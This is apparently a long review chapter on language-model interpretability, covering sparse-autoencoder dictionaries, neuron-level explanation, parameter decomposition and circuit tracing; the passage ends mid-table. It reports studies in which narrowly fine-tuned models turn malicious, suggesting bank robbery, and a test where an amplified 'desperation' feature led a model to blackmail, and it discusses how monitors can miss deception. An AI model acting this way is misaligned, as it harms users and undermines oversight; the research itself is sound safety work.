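The most persuasive use of a dictionary on a large model so far is OpenAI's investigation of "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers, each set about a single subject such as health, law or car maintenance. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

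To find out what had changed inside, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer as it processed ordinary pretraining text. Their method had four steps:

1. Run the original and the retrained models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and record how much each feature's average activation changes.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activations rose the most.
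3. Steer the original model with each of these, and keep the 10 that produce the most misaligned answers while no more than 10% of answers become incoherent. Check that subtracting the same directions makes the retrained models behave better.
4. Read the texts on which those 10 features are most active.

The strongest of the 10 features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a role. The team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others related to sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, and that training on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give them. Those characters behave badly on other subjects too, so the misbehaviour spreads.

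Among the models the team examined, the change in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature's activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas the behavioural test detected misalignment only once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. In the model trained on insecure code, further training on just 120 examples of secure code cut the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%.

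The researchers acknowledge that this was easier than an ordinary audit. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that reliably produced it, and were comparing versions of a model from before and after brief training. They also tested a less favourable case by ranking features using only the training examples, not the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, a list short enough for one person to read. Picking out the dangerous features without knowing what to look for would be harder, and the team did not test that.

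The pattern does not seem limited to one model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a similar experiment on four models, with misalignment rates of about 17% to 35%. Only 7–27% of the dictionary features changed. In every model, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active, while those for refusals and the assistant's identity became less active.

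### Dictionaries that split and disagree

Larger dictionaries add new features, but they also rearrange the ones that smaller dictionaries found. The 1-million-entry dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet contains a feature for San Francisco. The 4-million-entry dictionary has two narrower features in its place, and the largest has eleven. This is evidence that a dictionary is not simply a list of the concepts a model uses, because a larger list should add missing concepts and leave the others alone.

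Entries also merge concepts, like the French legal entry above. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the directions in an existing dictionary. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Neither level of description is obviously correct, and the researchers recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

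A more troublesome effect is absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for "lion". Training penalizes using both features on "lion" more than building the L direction into the "lion" feature. The general feature then stops activating on "lion", although its label still implies that it covers every word that starts with L. The same thing could happen to a general "deception" feature if the dictionary also had a feature for one common type of lie, and a monitor that relied on the general feature would miss that type.

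Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired up the features as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For dictionaries of 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. For a much smaller model, 42% were shared. When they trained nine dictionaries on that smaller model, about 35% of a typical dictionary's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and those trained with the older sparsity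 penalty overlapped more than those using TopK.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Those that don't reappear have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording. As a group, however, they reflect a space of a few dimensions that reappears in each run but is divided into different features. The disagreement between runs is therefore less of a problem for someone who wants the main features involved in an answer. But one dictionary still can't serve as an inventory of everything in the model, since a rerun would produce a different inventory.

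### High scores on random networks

The interpretability score was meant to show whether a dictionary had found something real. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested it with the random-weights check that saliency maps had failed. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then used a language model to label 100 features from each SAE and tested the labels. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially among the larger models.

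The labels for the random networks were accurate because even a random network turns each token into a distinctive vector, so an SAE can find a feature for a single word that a labeller can easily describe. When the researchers removed this regularity by giving a token a new random vector each time it appeared, scores fell close to chance. Unlike the scores, the range of tokens each feature responded to did separate trained networks from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in random ones they stayed tied to one or a few. A high average score therefore means that the features are easy to describe, not that the model has learned them.

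Reconstruction scores have a similar weakness. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 at a time, with some directions much more common than others. They then tested four types of SAE. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. These results show that an SAE can explain 65% of the variance, as the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries did, and still miss most of the true features. We can't infer how many those dictionaries found, because the data and the type of SAE were different.

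Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a real model while holding part of each dictionary at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, and came equally close on tests of probing and editing. I put less weight on this result than on the one from artificial data, because one of the most successful of these SAEs still had considerable room to learn. Training could move each of its directions until the cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8, and a direction moved that far can have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful one.

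### Dictionaries against probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed testing dictionaries on a task people care about, since dictionaries that find the right concepts should help with it. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how well SAEs detected harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks. The final test used 3,850 prompts from different sources with new jailbreaks, along with harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to rewrite a dangerous question in capital letters.

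An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream scored 0.999 on the final test, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. A detector using the best single dictionary feature could not fit even the training data. A detector using about 20 features did very well on prompts like those it was trained on, but distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts to rely less on accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat transcripts closed about half the gap.

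Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in the discussion of these results that they don't test what SAEs are claimed to do. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce better detectors, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. I think this is right about the detectors built from a few features, and the DeepMind team is also unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have done better. But the objection doesn't apply to another of the team's findings. A linear probe trained on the full reconstruction, with every feature available, scored about 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the original activations, because the dictionary had lost some of the relevant information.

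DeepMind's team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority after this, citing other groups' similar failures at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. It kept SAEs as a tool, partly because they had been useful in the same project. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless training set contained questions and the harmful one contained only instructions, so a detector could have succeeded by relying on punctuation. The team fixed the data, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could spot such accidental patterns about as well, so the dictionary may not have been essential even here.

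### Looking for unknown concepts

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons focus on the wrong kind of task. *Position* (2025) distinguishes tasks where the concept is an input, such as detecting harmful intent, from tasks where it is the output, such as finding out what biases a model's decisions. SAEs have mostly lost to other methods on the first kind. The paper expects them to be useful for the second, since nobody can train a probe for a property they haven't thought of. The persona study is an example of the second kind. The researchers knew that the model misbehaved, but they had no reason to train a probe for sarcastic fictional characters. They say that SAEs helped them make more progress, and make it faster, than simpler methods for finding directions.

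Marks thinks dictionaries could also help when people know which concept they want to examine but have no clean examples of it. It may be hard, for instance, to collect data that separates a model giving its own best answer from a model giving the answer it expects the user to believe. If a dictionary happened to contain separate features for the two, a person could pick the right one by its label. One of the DeepMind researchers doubted that such cases would come up often, because anyone prepared to put serious effort into interpretability could put the same effort into collecting data.

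As of 2026, Anthropic uses dictionaries mainly to find leads to investigate. According to the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, researchers usually start with a transcript in which a model did something worrying and look for important features that were active in it, such as distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use those features as probes on other transcripts, or trace how the features affected the model's answer.

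Labels alone are a poor guide to which features to investigate. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features from a transcoder, a related kind of dictionary trained to imitate part of the network's computation. Both features were active on the word "green" and had nearly identical descriptions. When researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed its answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mattered for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. Similarly, of several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, only one made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario when researchers amplified it.

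The team then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to affect a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. When it also saw the words each feature directly promotes and the later features it feeds into, its score improved to 0.355, which is still far from reliable.

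The other practical problem is volume. An ordinary SAE describes each token separately, so a long transcript can yield millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train the SAE on the average of the residual stream over a whole message:

$$\bar{x}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t,$$

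where $T$ is the number of tokens in the message. Details specific to one token mostly cancel out, while the topic, the tone and other properties of the whole message remain. With 128 active features per vector, a 351-token message produces about 45,000 feature activations under the ordinary method and 128 under this one.

The researchers tried this on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. In one example, the assistant says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the right answer is 88. The ordinary dictionary's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic. The most active features in the turn-averaged dictionary included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", which is what an auditor would want to know. The team picked this example by hand, but in a broader comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the turn-averaged features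 as a complete description of a message 77% of the time. The turn-averaged features were worse for telling messages apart. The judge could identify the right message out of ten 74% of the time using them and 95% of the time using ordinary features, which often name specific words.

A dictionary trained on turn averages reconstructs individual tokens worse than guessing zero would. Der and colleagues therefore also trained a combined version, in which half the features are trained to reconstruct the average and the full set is trained to reconstruct each token. Its error was 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens, compared with 0.097 for a dictionary trained only on averages and 0.162 for one trained only on tokens.

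## Neurons and weights as the units of explanation

The features in a dictionary only approximate what the model computes, and they change when researchers retrain the dictionary. Neurons have neither problem, because they are parts of the model itself and are the same for everyone who studies it. Most interpretability researchers stopped using neurons as a unit of explanation around 2023. In 2026, groups at the research lab Transluce, the interpretability company Goodfire and Anthropic each published evidence that the field had given up on neurons too early.

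### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In 2023, "Towards Monosemanticity" graded neurons in a one-layer language model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project that used a language model to describe neurons found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Both figures appear in Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire.

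The superposition hypothesis offered an explanation for these scores. If a network represents unrelated features with the same neurons, better descriptions of single neurons won't help, and researchers have to separate the features first. However, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) probed for more than 100 features in seven language models, using probes limited to a few neurons each, and found a great deal of interpretable structure.

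Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, sort the case against neurons as units of explanation into three objections. Neurons often become strongly active on several unrelated inputs. Models seem to represent the same concept differently in different layers. Facts seem to be spread over many neurons, so that no single neuron explains much.

Researchers have returned to neurons partly because dictionaries disappointed them. Besides the familiar problems of error, splitting and absorption, Arora, Wu and colleagues point to the extra computing needed to apply dictionaries throughout a model's training, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Researchers also have better tools than in 2023, including language-model agents that can run experiments on a neuron before describing it. Some researchers now also ask a different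 question about each neuron, one that depends on how neurons in current models work.

### What a gated neuron reads and writes

The neuron described at the start took one reading of the residual stream and passed it through a nonlinear function. Llama, Qwen and many other current models use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron takes two readings and multiplies them. For a stream vector $x$, the activation is

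$$n = \mathrm{SiLU}(x\cdot w^{\text{gate}})\,(x\cdot w^{\text{up}}), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the neuron adds $n\,w^{\text{out}}$ to the stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The first reading therefore acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second reading determines how much the neuron writes and with which sign.

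| Gate reading | After SiLU | Input reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.93 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 3.93 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −4 | −0.07 | 3 | −0.2 |
| −4 | −0.07 | −3 | 0.2 |

A gated neuron can write its fixed vector with either a positive or a negative sign. The two signs may have quite different effects, and researchers often describe them separately, as the neuron's two poles.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by what activates it, because it mixes computer security with the New Testament. But the tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" in both cases, so it has a single function when judged by its output. An automatically generated description of when the neuron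 activates doesn't mention John. The gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the reverse of the neuron's output vector promotes the name.

To see how common this is, Shone and Dunlap read neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This only partly answers the first objection. A neuron always writes some multiple of the same vector, so the result shows that the vector rarely mixes concepts, but it doesn't show that anyone could predict when the neuron will write it. Because the test relies on the lens, it also has the same blind spots for longer phrases and early layers.

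To address the second objection, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Researchers can therefore compare a neuron in layer 10 with one in layer 20, at least approximately, without translating between them. They accept the observation behind the third objection but not its conclusion. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. For the capital of France, they might include some for France and some for capital cities. A person can therefore use these neurons to understand how the model recalls the fact, even though deleting it remains difficult.

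Steering with a neuron requires no training because each neuron already has an output vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The paper also uses neurons in audits.

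### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons directly with dictionary features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and measured how much higher it scored the verb "are" than "is". Each opening was paired with its singular or plural counterpart, in this case "The parent". The openings followed four patterns, some with a distracting noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each pattern, they used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 others to test it.

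A circuit here is a set of neurons at particular token positions. Let $m(M)$ be the full model's preference for the correct verb, $m(C)$ the preference when every neuron outside the circuit takes its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ the preference when all of them do. The faithfulness score is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 5 points, but by only 1 point when every neuron is set to its average. A circuit that produces a preference of 4.6 points has a faithfulness of $(4.6 - 1)/(5 - 1) = 0.9$. The researchers also ran the reverse test, which sets the circuit's own neurons to their averages and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If the circuit is complete, the preference should fall to 1 point, which is a score of 0.

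Earlier studies had found that neurons performed much worse than dictionary features on such tests. Arora and colleagues attribute most of the gap to those studies' use of the MLP layer's output, which is added to the residual stream, instead of the neurons' activations. A circuit made of the stream's individual coordinates, which mean nothing on their own, needs a great many of them. Using the neurons' activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

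The rest of the gap came from how neurons were ranked by importance. The standard method estimates a neuron's effect by averaging over a series of steps between the two sentences, which is slow and noisy. Its replacement, RelP, multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by its estimated effect on the verb score, using a simplified network whose nonlinear parts are frozen at their current values. RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten. With both changes, circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests and were about as small as those made from dictionary features. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at every token position.

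This is good evidence that dictionaries aren't necessary for finding small circuits, though the task is narrow. Because the averages come from similar sentences, the 200 neurons explain how the model chooses between "is" and "are", but not how it predicts that a verb comes next. The dictionaries were also off-the-shelf, with eight times as many features as the stream has dimensions, and better ones might have improved the results. The researchers also tried a second task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and steering them changed the model's answer.

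### One main job per neuron

A circuit can be small even if no one can interpret its neurons. Cammarata's essay makes the stronger claim that most neurons can be interpreted. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor uses close to the main one. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The essay reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

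Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as an alternative to superposition for explaining neurons that seem to do several things. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons groups unrelated features together in one neuron because they don't interfere with each other, so knowing one of the neuron's meanings tells you almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalization, a neuron develops new meanings during training from the ones it already has. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

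The difference matters because researchers would have to undo arbitrary packing before they could study the network, whereas they can follow a chain of neighbouring meanings one neuron at a time. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the examples that first convinced them of superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, as if stored there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. Cammarata attributes much of what else seems tangled in the model to flaws in its architecture, because retrained versions are far easier to interpret.

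Cammarata thinks the famous neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars is responding to a V shape they share, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026). This example shows a weakness in the theory, because plenty of things contain a V, and a person who already knows what activates a neuron can usually think of some link. A stricter test would show a judge one of the neuron's meanings and ask them to pick the other from a list that includes decoys. The "do it yourself" neuron is better evidence, because "diy" appeared as an intermediate step during training and nobody had to supply the link afterwards.

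The 90% figure depends heavily on how one counts, as Cammarata acknowledges in a long footnote. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. It has one job if only strong activations count, but if weak ones count too, the answer depends on whether steam engines and the Titanic are "one thing". The automated tool also made mistakes, listing unrelated jobs for this neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come. Cammarata adds that in small samples examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, counting strong activations only. This standard is looser than having one main job, and the figure is close to the sum of the 90% and the 7%.

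According to the same footnote, the essay includes a single number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one. The models, the tools and the standard for success have all changed since 2023, so comparing 90% with that year's 1.7% does not show that networks have become fifty times more readable.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tests more of these claims in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, starting with how much weak activations matter. On every token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This suggests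 that ignoring weak activations when counting a neuron's functions is more reasonable than it first appears.

A 2.9% rise in loss may still hide real damage, as the high score of GPT-4's dictionary did. The 92.2% figure also leaves out the "shared expert", a block of neurons that processes every token and that the researchers did not touch. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counts those neurons too and finds that the experiment kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all of them together lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12%. The model is still sparse by this count, but less so than the 92.2% figure suggests. The post, which covers 23 open models, also shows that bigger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more of them per token.

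inneratom-ai raises another doubt about mixture-of-experts models. Before any expert runs, a component called the router decides which experts will process each token. A neuron in an expert that receives mostly legal text will look specialised in law, whatever it does with that text. In two other models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method in place of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as before. Much of the apparent cleanness there came from the sorting. This may not carry over to Goodfire's model, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert receives it, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model.

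Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron when it is strongly active, and which later ones use its output. They grouped cases with similar connections into "modes". Two very different texts can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

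Finally, language-model agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test, since a rough idea of the topic would often be enough.
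- **Simulation.** A model used the description to guess the neuron's activation token by token, where the neuron was strongly active. The researchers switched the neuron off, inserted the guesses in its place and measured how much of the damage they repaired. The answer was 73% of the damage that could be repaired at all.
- **Writing new text.** From the description alone, a model wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

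Simulation is the most informative of these because it tests strength and timing and measures the effect on the model. If switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the best possible repair would recover 0.008 of this, then 73% means that the guesses recover about 0.006. This is impressive for a short description, but it covers one neuron at a time. Replacing thousands of neurons with guesses at once could give much worse results.

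All these scores also depend on the texts used. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability is supposed to help with situations nobody has seen before, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to use the descriptions for safety, because a description that works on ordinary web text might fail on the strange prompts where models misbehave.

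A neuron's meaning may also depend on how active it is. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* finds that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept respond to other concepts, but that each concept tends to produce its own range of activation values, with little overlap between the ranges. If moderate activations have distinct meanings, a description of only the strongest activations will miss those meanings. Tigges and colleagues' sparsity result suggests that they don't matter much for average loss, though they could still matter for a particular prompt.

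### What single neurons leave out

The essay attracted much excitement and some sharp criticism, much of it in the MIT Technology Review article that Media Monitor summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the good news has limits, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

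Calling this a hunch was fairer in October than it is now, since Goodfire published its measurements three weeks later. Hilton's estimate is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't contradict the 90% figure, because Cammarata counts neurons whose main function someone can name, whereas Hilton is talking about the workings of the whole model. Someone could know that one neuron detects the Titanic and another promotes the word "boat" without knowing whether the first ever drives the second, on which prompts, and what else has to happen first. Llama 3.1 8B, a relatively small model, has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers.

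A list of neurons also omits attention, which moves information between positions. If a model answers a question using a name from three pages earlier, the neurons may show that the name has arrived but not why an attention head retrieved that name rather than another. Arora and colleagues' circuits have this gap because RelP freezes the attention weights at their values on the prompt, so it doesn't explain why each head attended where it did.

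Llama 3.1 8B has 112 neurons for every dimension of its residual stream, so many of the vectors these neurons write to it must overlap. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that superposition occurs in the stream but not among the neurons, because the stream has a greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons and the earlier theory could still be right about the stream.

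Overlap makes it hard to read connections from the weights. The direct connection between two neurons, sometimes called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the vector the earlier neuron writes and a vector the later one reads. When thousands of vectors share a small space, many of these products are far from zero by chance, so two neurons can seem strongly connected even though they are never active on the same text. Anthropic found that many virtual weights between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) use the term "interference weights" for connections that are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a one-layer transformer small enough to examine in full and scored each weight by how much it affects the output and whether that effect helps.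 Nobody has yet used this method to separate real connections from accidental ones in a large model.

Neurons may also do things together that their separate descriptions don't predict. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained pairs of steering vectors in which each vector made a language model perform one task, but their sum made it perform an unrelated one. Another vector produced a different task at each of four strengths. Neurons also act by adding vectors to the stream, so in principle two well-understood neurons could combine in the same surprising way. However, Hewitt built these vectors to behave oddly, so they show that such effects are possible, but not how often ordinary neurons produce them. There is some evidence of the problem in an unmodified network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*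 reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than explanations based on the main patterns of joint activity.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition tries to find a network's mechanisms in its weights, without assuming that each mechanism is a neuron. The method applies to attention as well, since attention heads also consist of weight matrices. Because the weights are the same for every prompt, a good account of them might cover prompts that nobody has tried.

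The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W=\sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where each piece reads one direction $v_c$ and writes one direction $u_c$. Any matrix has endless decompositions of this kind, so researchers need a reason to prefer one. They look for a split in which each input needs as few pieces as possible. A small matrix shows how this works. Let the two rows be the input weights of two neurons:

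$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the only inputs that ever occur are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The best split is then by columns:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first input uses only the first piece and the second input only the second. Each piece feeds both neurons, so looking at one neuron at a time would mix the two mechanisms. Now suppose the inputs are always $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$. The best split is by rows:

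$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each input again needs only one piece, but this time each piece is exactly one neuron. Researchers can therefore use parameter decomposition to find out whether neurons are the right unit. The example also shows that the answer depends on the inputs as well as the weights, so the method doesn't entirely escape the problem of untested prompts.

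In a real network the pieces have to be learned. One version, stochastic parameter decomposition, trains a small helper network to estimate how important each piece is on each input. Training has three aims: the pieces must add up to the original weights, the helper should mark as few pieces as possible as important, and the model's output should stay the same when the unimportant pieces run at random strengths between zero and full. Deleting all the unimportant pieces would be a weaker test, because two pieces that both affect the output but cancel each other would look unnecessary. At random strengths they no longer cancel, so the output changes.

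Goodfire has since applied a version called VPD to a language model. Linsefors reports that it found fewer live pieces in the MLP layers than those layers have neurons, and takes this as a reason to doubt that neurons are in superposition. If the network were packing many extra mechanisms into its neurons, one would expect a higher count. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a method that rewards using few pieces per input may lower the count by merging mechanisms that usually work together, much as a sparse autoencoder can learn a single feature for French legal documents.

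## Tracing how a model reaches one answer

A list of a model's neurons or features doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer. For example, a model might complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might reach the same answer through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

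Circuit tracing is a method for telling such possibilities apart. Researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt, and then test it by intervening in the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the best-known version. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

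### Imitating the MLP layers

With sparse autoencoders, it is hard to tell how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it, because each feature usually corresponds to a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) addressed this problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, using only a few active features at a time, whereas a sparse autoencoder reproduces the vector it receives. Researchers can then follow the transcoder's features through the layer instead of the neurons.

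Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{k\le \ell}W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{k}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ lists the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ approximates the MLP layer's output. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

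Features that write to many layers make graphs shorter. A model often strengthens the same concept over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer represents this as a chain of nearly identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in the first layer.

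### A replacement model for one prompt

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model made of readable features and the original attention heads. This model is a rough copy of the original, and small errors in its early layers grow in later ones. On prompts that an 18-layer test model got right with at most 80% confidence, the replacement's top choice of next token matched the original's 50% of the time.

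The team therefore builds a more exact copy for each prompt it studies. It runs the original model on the prompt and fixes the copy's attention weights and normalisation factors at the values from that run. It also adds the transcoder's error to each imitated MLP output. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. The copy is built to give exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

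With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the strength of the connection is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ measures how strongly the target reads what the source writes, either directly from the stream or after attention heads have moved it to another position. The connections into a feature add up to its value before JumpReLU. Here are some invented numbers for a feature that promotes the word "Austin":

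| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
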